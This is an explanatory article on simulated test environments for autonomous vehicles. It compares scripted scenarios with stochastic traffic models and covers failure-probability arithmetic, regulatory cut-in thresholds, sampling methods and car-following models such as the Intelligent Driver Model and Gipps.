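# Hand-designed and stochastic simulation environments for testing autonomous systems

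## What a simulated test environment is and why rare failures escape it

A simulated test environment is a computer model of the surroundings in which an autonomous system will work. For a driverless car, the model contains the road and its other users, while for an aircraft collision-avoidance system it contains nearby air traffic. Because testing in real traffic is slow and dangerous, engineers run the system inside the model, vary what happens around it and record whether it fails.

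Engineers build simulated test environments in two ways. In a hand-designed environment, experts write the scenarios, set their parameter ranges and define the rules for how simulated road users or aircraft behave. A stochastic environment model draws events from a probability distribution, usually fitted to recordings of real traffic. Either kind can miss a rare failure, which occurs so infrequently in normal operation that ordinary testing will probably not reveal it.

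### The parts of a simulated test

The system under test is the driving software or collision-avoidance logic being checked for safety. Testers usually treat it as a black box, feeding it inputs and observing its outputs without relying on knowledge of its internals. In a large neural network, those internals are too complex to reason about.

The environment model determines what everything outside the system being tested does, such as when another car changes lane or whether a pedestrian steps out. The simulator computes where every object will be a fraction of a second later and what the sensors would register then. For example, *Cam2Sim* (2026) is a tool that rebuilds recorded drives inside the driving simulator CARLA. The simulator renders a camera image, a neural network called DAVE-2 turns the image into a steering command, and the simulator moves the car accordingly and renders the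 next image.

A test also needs a rule for what counts as a failure. For aircraft, a common one is the near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. How testers define failure greatly affects how many they count. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, describes sorting 736 public-road crashes of vehicles with the automation engaged. Its researchers judged only 22% severe enough that a reasonable person would have reported them to the police.

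Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) give these parts a notation in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*. They call anything the environment does to the system a disturbance, and write the whole sequence of disturbances in one run as x. When the system and the simulator are held fixed, x determines the run's trajectory f(x), the record of where everything was at each moment. The run fails if that trajectory violates the safety property ψ, for instance "no near mid-air collision at any time".

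### Surroundings that react and surroundings that do not

*Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), a study of what practitioners need, defines a closed-loop run as one in which the system's outputs influence its later inputs. For example, when the car brakes, the gap ahead of it grows, the vehicle in front looks smaller in the next image, and the driver behind brakes too. In a replay, the simulator moves the other road users along recorded paths regardless of what the system under test does.

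Researchers do not use the term "closed-loop" uniformly. *DriveE2E* (2025) has it in its title, yet only the sensor images respond to the tested car; the other vehicles follow their recordings. This difference matters when testing interactions between drivers. For example, a recording may show one car cutting in ahead of another, whose human driver only eased off the accelerator. If the system under test brakes hard instead, the vehicle behind keeps to its recorded path and hits the tested car, so the log shows a crash that an attentive driver would have avoided. Replaying recordings can also make the system look safer than it is, because a recorded driver who gave way to a human will also give way to the software, however aggressively it merges. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) sets up 2,636 scenarios in which the tested car departs from the recording, to measure how well models of the surrounding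 traffic respond.

Testers still have reasons to choose replay. It uses real motion, as *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) points out, and it is the same test every time. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) describes training with reactive traffic but testing on replay, because errors in the traffic model would otherwise mix with errors in the system under test. For example, in *SinD 2.0* (2026), which uses drone recordings of signalised intersections, the collision rate of even the most stable of three driving controllers rose to 29.6% once the surrounding traffic could react. Some of that rise presumably reflects weaknesses that replay had hidden, and some may come from the traffic model, but the collision rate alone is not enough to tell how much comes from each.

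The way a simulator draws a car can change the result of a test. *RECAST* (2026) reports an experiment that inserted a car into scenes recorded by the robotaxi company Waymo. The inserted car cut in front of the tested car, approached it head-on or stood still facing it. The outcomes differed with the rendering method, even though the driving software and the inserted car's states stayed the same. Such effects contribute to the reality gap, the difference between what happens in a simulated run and in the matching real one.

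### One cut-in, built two ways

An expert scripting a cut-in starts with a scenario, which is a description of a course of events. In this one, a car in the next lane moves in front of the system under test and continues at a lower speed. The expert then chooses which parameters can vary, such as the gap at the moment of the lane change and the difference in speed, and gives each a range. Setting every parameter to a specific value turns the scenario into a test case, which a simulator can run and the system can pass or fail.

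A modeller who works from data collects recorded cut-ins, measures the gap and the speed difference in each, and fits a probability distribution to the pairs. Every run then begins with a draw from that distribution. Most draws are uneventful, because most real cut-ins are. More ambitious models give each background vehicle (any simulated road user other than the system under test) a probability of braking, accelerating or changing lane at each moment, so cut-ins arise from the traffic without being scheduled.

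A simple calculation shows what both kinds of test examine. Suppose the system under test takes half a second to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared, while the other car holds its speed. If the other car is slower by v metres per second, the gap shrinks by 0.5v metres during the reaction and by another v²/10 metres before the speeds match. The cars collide if the initial gap is smaller than 0.5v + v²/10 metres. The probabilities in the last column below are invented for illustration.

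| Cut-in | Gap | Speed difference | Gap needed | Result | Chance per cut-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 20 m | 5 m/s | 5 m | Pass | Nearly all |
| Close | 12 m | 10 m/s | 15 m | Crash | 1 in 10,000 |
| Violent | 5 m | 15 m/s | 30 m | Crash | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The script supplies everything in the table except the last column. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines both approaches, using predefined scenarios that a vehicle passes or fails and a model of natural traffic to estimate its crash rate. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports both results for the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe, which showed 6 of 14 driving skills and crashed about 3 times per 1,000 miles.

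### Why driving alone cannot settle the matter

That crash rate is a failure probability, the chance of failure per run, mile or flight hour when conditions occur as often as they do in reality. The obvious way to measure it is to drive and count crashes. In *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how much driving that would take.

Start with the most favourable record, one with no crash in it. If a car has a probability r of crashing in each mile, independently of the other miles, its chance of covering n miles without a crash is (1 − r)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below r, a tester needs enough miles that a car with rate r would have had only a 5% chance of such a clean record:

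(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r) ≈ 3/r

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and, for small r, ln(1 − r) is almost exactly −r.

For a rate of 3 crashes per million miles, the rule requires 1 million crash-free miles. That is close to the US rate for 2022, which Waymo puts at 3.3 vehicles in police-reported crashes per million miles. Deaths are much rarer. Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which requires about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. The death rate has changed little since 2013. NHTSA (2026), the US road-safety regulator, estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025.

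The rule is hard to satisfy, even for a safe car. Over 3/r miles, a car exactly at the benchmark has three failures on average, so it produces a clean record only one time in twenty. Even a car ten times as safe would have at least one failure about a quarter of the time. Once failures occur, the tester has to estimate their rate, which takes far longer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that it would take 8.8 billion miles to estimate the fatality rate to within 20%, and 11 billion to have an 80% chance of detecting that a car is 20% safer than human drivers.

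*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that billion-mile estimates of this kind rest on the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This objection does not apply to the 275 million figure, which comes from the formula above. It applies only weakly to the 8.8 billion figure, because Kalra and Paddock expect 96 deaths over that distance, well above the 30 events they set as the threshold for the approximation. The website Driverless Future makes the smaller criticism that RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths. Using fatal crashes, it calculates 291 million miles.

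By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, just short of the 275 million. But the record includes a death. According to tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell, and died after being hit by another car. Whether that death reflects on the software is debatable, but the human benchmark counts deaths regardless of fault. With one death, the version of Kalra and Paddock's formula that allows for failures requires about 435 million miles. Waymo reports no separate result for deaths because it says it has too few miles.

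Common crashes are easier to measure than rare ones. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports the IIHS finding that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Such evidence is available only after the cars are on the road. Waymo's published rates also combine many versions of its software, so they are weaker evidence of how the next release will perform than of how the fleet has performed.

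### Three questions a test can answer

Simulation can come before deployment, but what it can establish depends on the question. Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks.

- **Falsification** asks whether any failure exists. The tester looks for a disturbance sequence x whose trajectory f(x) violates ψ.
- **Most-likely failure analysis** asks which failure is likeliest. Among all the failing sequences, the tester looks for the one with the highest probability p(x).
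- **Failure probability estimation** asks how probable failure is. The tester computes P_fail, the expected share of runs that fail when x occurs with probability p(x).

Either crash in the cut-in table is enough to answer the falsification question. The close cut-in is the most likely failure, a hundred times as common as the violent one. The failure probability is the sum of the two chances, about 1 in 9,900 cut-ins.

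A hand-designed environment can help only with falsification. A crash in a scripted test case proves that a failure exists, but a pass is evidence only about that case and perhaps similar ones. The other two tasks require p(x), which a script doesn't include. The script doesn't show whether the close cut-in or the violent one is more likely, so an engineer with time to fix only one of the crashes can't use it to choose. A tester who has run 1,000 scripted cut-ins without a crash also can't use the 3/r rule to claim fewer than 3 failures per 1,000 real cut-ins. The rule assumes that test conditions have the same range and frequency as ordinary driving, but an expert chose how often each scripted case occurs. *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Thomas, 2016) attached the same proviso to RAND's figures.

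The probabilities can come from expert judgement instead of recordings, as Corso and colleagues allow. A hand-written scenario becomes a stochastic model once every parameter value has a probability. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) used such a model to test a neural network that detects runways from an aircraft's camera. They varied the angle of approach and the distance to the runway, and weighted each missed runway by how likely those conditions were in operation. Estimating the failure probability this way also answers the other two questions, because the procedure collects failures as it runs and the tester can pick out the most likely.

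Hand-designed and stochastic environments miss rare failures for different reasons. A hand-designed environment misses a failure when nobody wrote down the conditions that produce it. Those conditions can be ordinary. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90% of autonomous-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. An expert who concentrates on spectacular hazards may leave out such ordinary conditions.

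A stochastic model can include the right conditions but generate them too rarely for a test to encounter them. As on the road, a tester needs about 3 million cut-ins for a 95% chance of drawing the violent one at least once. A simulation that reproduces traffic at its natural frequencies needs as many simulated miles as a real fleet needs real ones, and Liu and colleagues consider brute-force mileage impractical even in a computer. Importance sampling can reduce the number of runs needed by drawing dangerous conditions more often than they occur and reweighting the results to correct for it. But it does not correct errors in the fitted distribution, p(x). If p(x) makes violent cut-ins ten times too rare, their contribution to the estimated failure probability will be ten times too small, however many runs the tester adds.

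## Writing test scenarios by hand

An expert who writes a test environment by hand starts with a list of what the system must handle and ends with individual cases and a rule for passing them. For fully automated vehicles, EU law sets out much of this procedure in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which governs their approval. One of its annexes contains principles for deriving scenarios from the operating domain, meaning the roads, weather and speeds in which the vehicle has to work.

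### From the operating domain to a scenario

The procedure begins with a list of objects and what each might do. The regulation's example has ten events for other vehicles, including cutting in, turning and straying over from the opposite lane. It also has three events for pedestrians, six for cyclists, four for animals, and a few for debris and objects such as shopping carts. A second table matches events to suitable responses. When another vehicle cuts in, for example, the system under test should yield, slow down, stop or follow it. These everyday combinations form the nominal scenarios. The manufacturer adds critical scenarios, for example by pushing everyday ones to extreme values, and failure scenarios, in which part of the driving system breaks down.

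Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, named the stages that follow:

- A **functional scenario** describes the situation in words, such as a car following a truck in the right-hand lane of a curving motorway.
- A **logical scenario** replaces the words with parameters and gives each a range. Here they include the width of the lane, the radius of the curve and the position of each vehicle. "Following" becomes a condition that the truck's position is ahead of the car's.
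- A **concrete scenario** gives every parameter a single value. Once the engineer adds the behaviour expected of the system, it is ready to run as a test case.

Menzel and colleagues recommend a fixed vocabulary for the first stage, because experts differ in the terms and level of detail they use. An engineer can then produce many functional scenarios by swapping one term for another. But the scenarios can include only what the vocabulary covers, so none will contain a flooded lane if it has no term for one.

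### Where the scenarios come from

Song, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *In the Driver's Seat*, interviewed nine practitioners, each from a different company. The practitioners' scenarios came from standards and regulations, expert knowledge, recorded driving and automatic generation.

Crash records describe dangers that really occurred. Zhou (2025), in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, started from 143 crashes between passenger cars in China and built a scenario for the most common type, the rear-end crash. Zhou set it in clear weather and daylight, on a dry, straight, six-lane road with no traffic signals or visual obstructions. Each of these features is common, but the combination may not be. If they occurred independently, only about 3% of the crashes, or five of the 143, would have had all of them. Zhou also removed outlying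 parameter values, so the average deceleration of the car in front is at most 1.85 m/s², which is mild braking. Most crash records also describe the mistakes of human drivers, so they may miss situations that people handle easily but software does not.

Standards and regulations supply scenario catalogues that every manufacturer can share. For example, *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) mentions a carmaker that derived its logical scenarios for an automated lane-keeping system from a UN regulation. However, manufacturers know a published catalogue in advance and can tune their systems to it. Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022) report in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* that, for this reason, regulators discussed letting test authorities run any scenario they liked.

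Experts can use hazard analysis to identify dangerous events that have never happened. They combine possible malfunctions with driving situations and rate each combination by how often the situation arises, how severe the harm could be and whether anyone could still control the outcome. Menzel and colleagues describe a project that did this for a driverless vehicle protecting roadworks on a motorway's hard shoulder, analysing every combination of the team's scenario elements with descriptions of functional failures. Such an analysis covers only the elements and failures the team has listed, and it doesn't determine the speeds and distances at which the system would fail.

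Past incidents show how factors combine. Neis and Beyerer (2024), in *Literature Review on Maneuver-Based Scenario Description for Automated Driving Simulations*, describe the fatal Tesla crash of 2016. The system did not detect a truck crossing its path, neither driver was paying enough attention, and the car did not monitor its driver adequately. A team that recreates this crash knows that its scenario is possible, but the scenario covers only one combination of factors, which the team knows about only because someone died in the crash.

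### Choosing parameters and writing the script

Liu and colleagues describe a cut-in with the same two parameters as the earlier example, the gap and the difference in speed. To make the test easy to repeat on a track, they assume the other car holds its speed once it starts to move sideways and does not react. Mattas and colleagues use four parameters: the distance, the forward speed of each car and the other car's sideways speed. Neither version includes a wet road or a second car behind.

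Each parameter then needs a range. The EU regulation requires manufacturers to support their assumptions with evidence, such as driving data or accident records. Under the regulation, the ranges for critical scenarios should also extend beyond the values already observed. A range limited to recorded values could miss rare failures that occur under more extreme conditions.

The expert also has to write the scenario in a form that a simulator can execute, and Neis and Beyerer compare two such forms. A trajectory-based script gives each vehicle's path as coordinates, which reproduces a recording exactly but ties the scenario to one stretch of road. A manoeuvre-based script lists actions and the conditions that trigger them, so the expert can move a cut-in from a straight road to a curve, or to a country that drives on the left. OpenSCENARIO, a standard from the industry body ASAM, is a step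 towards a general language for manoeuvre-based scripts.

The choice of trigger affects what the test examines. A cut-in that starts five seconds into the run produces the intended gap only if the tested car is travelling at the speed the expert assumed. If the script instead starts the cut-in when the cars are a set distance apart, the gap does not depend on that assumption.

### Where hard becomes impossible

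Some combinations of parameter values contradict the scenario, such as a truck placed behind the car that is supposed to follow it. Test writers can rule these out by setting conditions between parameters. Other combinations could occur on the road but would make a crash unavoidable for any car, and ruling these out takes a calculation.

The earlier cut-in calculation started from the car's braking and gave the gap it needs. Rearranged, it gives the deceleration needed for a gap of g metres, a closing speed of v metres per second and a reaction time of t seconds:

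v² / (2 × (g − vt))

If the closing speed is 10 m/s and the reaction time is 0.5 seconds, the car covers 5 m of the gap before it brakes. A 15 m gap leaves 10 m for braking and requires a deceleration of 5 m/s². A 10 m gap leaves 5 m and requires 10 m/s², which is more than most tyres can deliver even on a dry road. With a 5 m gap, the cars touch just as braking begins, so no brakes could prevent the crash.

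Liu and colleagues sort cut-ins by this required deceleration into five levels, from trivial to infeasible, and run none from either extreme. Leaving out the infeasible cases seems fair, since an unavoidable crash reveals little about the software. But someone has to decide which cases are infeasible, and regulators have set the threshold in different places.

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping on motorways. According to Mattas and colleagues, it requires the system to avoid a cut-in crash if the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed v, in m/s) is more than v/12 + 0.35 seconds. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the threshold is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 m. The EU regulation assumes the same braking, 6 m/s², but allows 0.25 seconds instead of 0.35 for the system to react and the brakes to build up, so its threshold gap at the same speed is 10.8 m.

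The effect on a test score can be large. For example, a test might have 20 cut-ins at a closing speed of 10 m/s, with gaps from 5 m to 24 m in steps of 1 m. A car that reacts after 0.5 seconds and brakes at 5 m/s² would avoid a crash at gaps of 15 m or more.

| Where the tester draws the line | Shortest gap counted | Cases | Passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No line | 5 m | 20 | 10 | 50% |
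| Braking of 10 m/s² after 0.5 s | 10 m | 15 | 10 | 67% |
| EU regulation | 11 m | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| UN Regulation 157 | 12 m | 13 | 10 | 77% |
| The tested car's own braking | 15 m | 10 | 10 | 100% |

The car behaves the same way in every row. In the last row, the tester used the car's own limits to define what is possible, so any car with weak brakes would score 100% by that standard.

Moving the line is sometimes justified. The EU regulation assumes braking of only 2.4 m/s² in a cut-in for vehicles with standing passengers, because hard braking could throw them to the floor. This moves the line to 22.4 m. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) removes the line for automated valet parking, where speeds stay at or below 30 km/h. A car parking itself must avoid every collision with anything that cuts in, crosses or stands in its path.

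A line based on emergency braking also leaves out what a driver could have done earlier. Mattas and colleagues simulated thousands of cut-ins to compare the Regulation 157 formula with three driver models. One comes from the same regulation and represents a competent and careful human, who takes 0.75 seconds to react and does not brake hard while the time to collision exceeds 2 seconds. The other two represent drivers who anticipate danger. They avoided crashes that both of the regulation's methods classed as unpreventable, mainly when the gap was long and the other car drifted across slowly. In recordings from German motorways, some real drivers did the same, slowing down seconds before the other car reached the lane marking. A system that never anticipates danger can therefore crash where a careful person would not, and the regulation would still class the crash as unpreventable.

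Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman conclude in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* that the regulation's driver models need substantial improvement, including in how they account for the urgency of a situation. *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021) objects to applying the cut-in formula only once the other vehicle is more than 30 cm into the lane, because an automated car could often recognise the manoeuvre sooner. The EU kept this condition in the final text.

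*A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) simulates a skilled, attentive driver and sets the threshold for a preventable collision at a 50% chance that this driver fails to prevent it. When the car is travelling at 10 m/s, every cut-in with a gap above 20 m counts as preventable. This makes the standard explicit, but the result depends on the simulated driver and on the choice of 50%.

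### Picking the cases to run

Even after the tester has removed the impossible cases, a continuous range contains infinitely many values. The simplest way to choose among them is a grid, in which the tester picks a few evenly spaced values for each parameter and runs every combination. With 10 values per parameter, a cut-in with two parameters takes 100 runs, and one with eight takes 100 million. At 10 seconds per run, one machine would need about 32 years to finish the larger grid. A thousand machines would finish it in 12 days, but two more parameters would raise that to more than three years.

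A grid can also miss a failure that lies between its points. Suppose a car fails only when each of three parameters falls within a band covering 2% of its range. The failure region is then 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02, or 8 millionths, of the space. A grid with 10 values per parameter has 1,000 points, spaced about 10% of the range apart along each parameter. If the region is equally likely to be anywhere, the chance that any of these points falls inside it is less than 1%.

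A set of 1,000 random draws from the same ranges also has about a 0.8% chance of finding this failure. Random draws do much better than the grid when only one parameter matters. If the car fails whenever the gap falls in a band covering 2% of its range, whatever the other two values are, about 20 of the 1,000 draws will land in that band. The grid tries only 10 different gaps, so it will probably miss the band.

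In a third method, the tester chooses cases so that every value of each parameter appears at least once with every value of every other parameter. For 8 parameters with 10 values each, this takes one or two hundred runs instead of 100 million. It works well for failures that need two conditions together, such as a short gap and a high closing speed. Other failures have more than two contributing factors, as the Tesla crash did. The method isn't guaranteed to find a failure that needs three particular values, because any three parameters have 1,000 combinations of values and 200 runs can include at most a fifth of them.

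Menzel and colleagues point out that such systematic methods, including testing values at the edges of each range, do not measure how much they have covered. Liu and colleagues try to provide a measure by assuming that a car that passes one case will also pass similar cases. They apply this assumption to a smaller range of cases when the case is harder, so difficult cut-ins need more runs. From these ranges they calculate a level of confidence that no failure remains. The assumption is reasonable for braking distance, which changes smoothly with speed. It is weaker for a neural network that might misread one particular image, and Liu and colleagues themselves call the failures of such systems unpredictable.

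A search can reduce the number of runs by using earlier results to choose the next case. For the driving system Baidu Apollo, Zhou's search found about 97% of the crash cases in a grid of 60,480 cases, but it could search only within that grid.

### Setting the pass rule

The simplest rule is that the car must not hit anything. Liu and colleagues apply it strictly: the car fails the whole scenario if it collides in even one test case. They also measure how close the car came to a collision, because a car that stops just short of a pedestrian may still have frightened the pedestrian. Too much caution is also a fault, because braking hard unexpectedly can cause a rear-end collision.

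The EU regulation adjusts the rule to what a car can achieve. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 km/h. If something hid the pedestrian, the car can hit them and still pass the test, as long as it reduces its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h.

### Scenarios that nobody wrote

More computing power helps when there are too many test cases to run, but not when a condition is missing from all of them. About 31% of the crashes in Zhou's data happened on wet, waterlogged or icy roads, and 28% happened at night, but none of the 60,480 test cases includes either condition. Zhou knew about both and left them out to keep the scenario typical, but conditions that nobody has thought of are a harder problem.

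The EU regulation's example inventory lists three pedestrian events, which are crossing at a crosswalk, crossing elsewhere and walking beside the road. Liu and colleagues recount that in 2023 a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged the person about 20 feet. A tester who worked only from those three events would have had no reason to check whether the car might drive on with somebody underneath it. The regulation does require manufacturers to go beyond its lists and cover "reasonably foreseeable" critical situations, but it was much harder to judge in 2022 whether this one was foreseeable than it is now.

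The nine practitioners whom Song and colleagues interviewed also said that rare and previously unseen situations are hard to anticipate, and none reported an established method for deciding when scenario coverage is sufficient. Statistical methods can estimate how many types of scenario remain unseen, but cannot identify them.

A proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, would let assessors identify situations missing from a manufacturer's evidence and request tests of them. Assessors' assumptions differ from the design team's, so they may find a gap before anyone is hurt. The UN rules for driverless vehicles adopted in June 2026 require continuous monitoring after release, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Monitoring can reveal situations that no one predicted, but only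 after the cars have encountered them.

### What hand-written scenarios do well

A written test case is the same every time. If last month's software passed a 15 m cut-in and this month's crashes, the engineer can rule out a change in the surroundings as the cause. The outcome may still vary, because the system under test can be inconsistent. One tester told Song and colleagues about critical failures that appeared only occasionally and were difficult to reproduce under identical conditions.

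Each case also has a reason behind it, which makes a failure easier to interpret. The EU's 2026 tests for valet parking require the tester to place a small object behind a curve, within a metre of the top of a downward ramp, and on the flat ground just beyond the ramp's foot. A car's sensors may get a late or awkward view of the road in these places. If the car fails to stop for the object only at the top of the ramp, engineers can start by checking what its sensors detect there.

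Finally, an expert can write a dangerous case without waiting for someone to record it. The German motorway recordings that Mattas and colleagues used contain no crashes. To see what a car does when another vehicle cuts in 10 m ahead at a closing speed of 10 m/s, a tester can set those two values and run the test.

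## Writing behaviour rules for simulated drivers

A script works as long as the expert can predict how the system under test will behave. In a cut-in test that lasts a few seconds, the other car can follow its instructions. Over a longer run, the system's own choices change what the other drivers should do. If it hesitates at a junction, for example, another driver may go first. To script every reply, the expert would need a separate branch for each possible response, and three possible responses at each of ten moments make 59,049 branches.

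Experts write general rules, such as "brake if the gap is too short for the speed", so that they don't have to describe every situation separately. Simulators such as SUMO and Vissim fill whole road networks with drivers that follow such rules. As Neis and Beyerer explain, each simulated vehicle has a start and a destination, a car-following rule that sets its speed, and a lane-change rule. At every time step, the simulator applies these rules to every vehicle and moves it forward. The system under test drives among these vehicles, and they react to it as they would to any other car.

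Wang, Guo and colleagues (2023) note in *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* that researchers used to apply driver models mainly to traffic flow. A researcher studying congestion needs simulated drivers to form realistic jams, but has little need for them to crash.

### The Intelligent Driver Model

The Intelligent Driver Model is a car-following rule that Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published in 2000, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*. It calculates a driver's acceleration from the car's speed, the gap to the car ahead and the closing speed:

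acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

Here s* is the gap the driver wants at that moment:

s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| v | Speed of the simulated car | 30 m/s |
| Δv | Closing speed | 10 m/s |
| s | Gap to the car ahead, bumper to bumper | 40 m |
| v₀ | Desired speed on an empty road | 33.3 m/s |
| T | Desired time headway (the gap in seconds of driving) | 1.5 s |
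| s₀ | Minimum gap in standing traffic | 2 m |
| a | Maximum acceleration | 1 m/s² |
| b | Comfortable braking | 1.5 m/s² |
| δ | Exponent that sets how acceleration fades near the desired speed | 4 |

The first two terms in the square brackets describe driving on an empty road. A stationary car accelerates at the full rate a, and its acceleration falls to zero as it reaches v₀. The third term makes the car brake, and because it contains the square of s*/s, halving the gap quadruples the braking.

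In steady traffic the desired gap is s₀ + vT, which is 47 m at 30 m/s. The last part of the formula increases this gap when the car is closing on the one ahead. Treiber and colleagues show the effect for a car approaching a stationary obstacle. If braking more gently than b would stop the car in time, the simulated driver starts even more gently and builds up towards b. If stopping takes more than b, the driver brakes harder than necessary, which brings the situation back under control and keeps the model free of crashes. For example, when b is 1.5 m/s² and stopping requires 3 m/s², the driver brakes at about 6 m/s².

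### Braking harder than a car can

In the example, the driver is travelling at 30 m/s, 40 m behind a car doing 20 m/s. The desired gap is 2 + 45 + 122.5 = 169.5 m, more than four times the actual gap. The square of that ratio is 17.95, so the acceleration is 1 × (1 − 0.66 − 17.95), or about −17.6 m/s². *Enhanced Intelligent Driver Model to Access the Impact of Driving Strategies* (Kesting, Treiber and Helbing, 2009) takes 8 m/s² as the physical limit for a car, so the simulated driver is braking more than twice as hard as a real car could.

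The driver doesn't need to brake that hard. If the car ahead holds its speed, a driver who reacts at once needs to brake at only 1.25 m/s². Even if the car ahead braked to a halt at 8 m/s², braking at 6.9 m/s² would be enough.

At shorter gaps, the impossible braking prevents a crash. With a gap of 5 m and the same speeds, the formula gives a deceleration of about 1,150 m/s², which would stop the car in less than 0.03 seconds. In the earlier cut-in calculation, a crash at this gap was unavoidable.

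Unrealistically hard braking by background vehicles can distort a test in either direction. Suppose the system under test pulls out 5 m in front of a background vehicle that is 10 m/s faster. On a real road this would cause a crash, but in the simulation the other driver stops in time and the system passes the test despite its dangerous manoeuvre. If the system is following a background vehicle that suddenly brakes at 17.6 m/s², it may hit that vehicle in a crash that could never happen on a real road.

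### The Gipps model and lane changes

The Gipps model, which dates from 1981, starts from a safety principle. The driver chooses the highest speed that would still allow a stop behind the car ahead if that car braked hard. At steady speeds, the condition is:

reaction distance + own braking distance ≤ gap + braking distance of the car ahead

The gap in this condition excludes a small margin that the driver keeps when stationary. A second formula limits the car's acceleration, and the driver uses the lower of the two results. Unlike the basic Intelligent Driver Model, the Gipps model includes a reaction time.

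Despite its safety principle, the model can produce collisions when a driver is prepared to brake harder than the car ahead. *Resolving Collisions for the Gipps Car-Following Model* (Lücken, 2019) gives an example with two cars travelling at 10 m/s. The follower needs about 21 m to stop: 10 m while reacting and 11 m while braking at 4.5 m/s². The leader brakes at only 1.5 m/s² and needs 33 m. The model's safety condition therefore holds even for a gap of −12 m, where the cars would overlap.

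The condition wrongly compares only the places where the two cars would come to rest. The follower would stop short of the leader's final position, but it runs into the leader while both are still moving. Lücken calls such collisions "a defect of the model itself", unrelated to the usual causes of real crashes, and removes them by checking the gap throughout braking. A tester who sees a background vehicle crash therefore has to find out whether a human driver could have crashed in the same way.

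Lane changes need a separate rule. *An Open-Source Microscopic Traffic Simulator* (2010) describes one called MOBIL, which uses the accelerations from the car-following model to make two checks. The safety check forbids a lane change if it would force the new follower to brake harder than a set limit. The incentive check allows the change only if the driver would gain enough acceleration from it. A "politeness factor" sets how much weight the driver gives to the effects on others, and a threshold prevents changes that bring almost no benefit.

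The safety check also removes many cut-ins that a tester would want to see. Suppose the braking limit is 4 m/s² and the driver plans to move in front of a car that is 10 m/s faster, with the speeds and parameters of the earlier example. The Intelligent Driver Model predicts braking within that limit only if the gap is at least 81 m, whereas the car in the earlier cut-in table needed only 15 m. The simulated traffic would therefore lack both the dangerous cut-ins with gaps below 15 m and the merely uncomfortable ones between 15 m and 81 m.

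Most simulators also keep each car in the middle of its lane until it changes lanes. Neis and Beyerer point out that a cut-in detector trained on such traffic would learn to treat any slight drift as the start of a lane change. Real drivers wander within their lanes, so tests in the same simulated traffic could not measure how often the detector would raise a false alarm on the road.

### Choosing the parameters

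The parameters have everyday meanings, but the modeller still has to choose their values. The traditional method is to adjust them until the simulation produces car counts and speeds similar to those measured by detectors in the road. Treiber and colleagues reproduced the main patterns of congestion on several German motorways with identical drivers, varying only the time headway T. Real drivers are not identical, so a model can evidently reproduce congestion patterns without representing individual drivers accurately.

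Simulated drivers can match a real road's traffic count without matching the gaps between its cars. If a car passes a detector every 1.5 seconds on average, the detector counts 2,400 cars an hour. The count is the same whether every driver passes 1.5 seconds after the one in front, or half pass after 0.5 seconds and the other half after 2.5 seconds. Only the second case includes tailgaters, the drivers most likely to hit a car that brakes suddenly.

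Modellers can also calibrate driver models to the movements of individual cars. In *Calibrating Car-Following Models using Trajectory Data*, Kesting and Treiber (2008) used recordings of three drivers in Stuttgart, each four to seven minutes long. They let a simulated driver follow the recorded car ahead and compared the simulated gap with the real one. A genetic algorithm then searched for better parameters by combining the most successful sets, changing them at random and testing the results.

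The best fits still had errors of 11% to 29%, and some fitted values were implausible. For two drivers, the desired speed came out at about 250 km/h, the highest value the search allowed. Those drivers had been stuck behind other cars throughout, so their recordings contained almost no information about how fast they would have liked to go. Comfortable braking ranged from about 0.6 to 3.7 m/s² across the fits. Much of the remaining error came from changes in each driver's behaviour over time, which no single set of parameters can capture.

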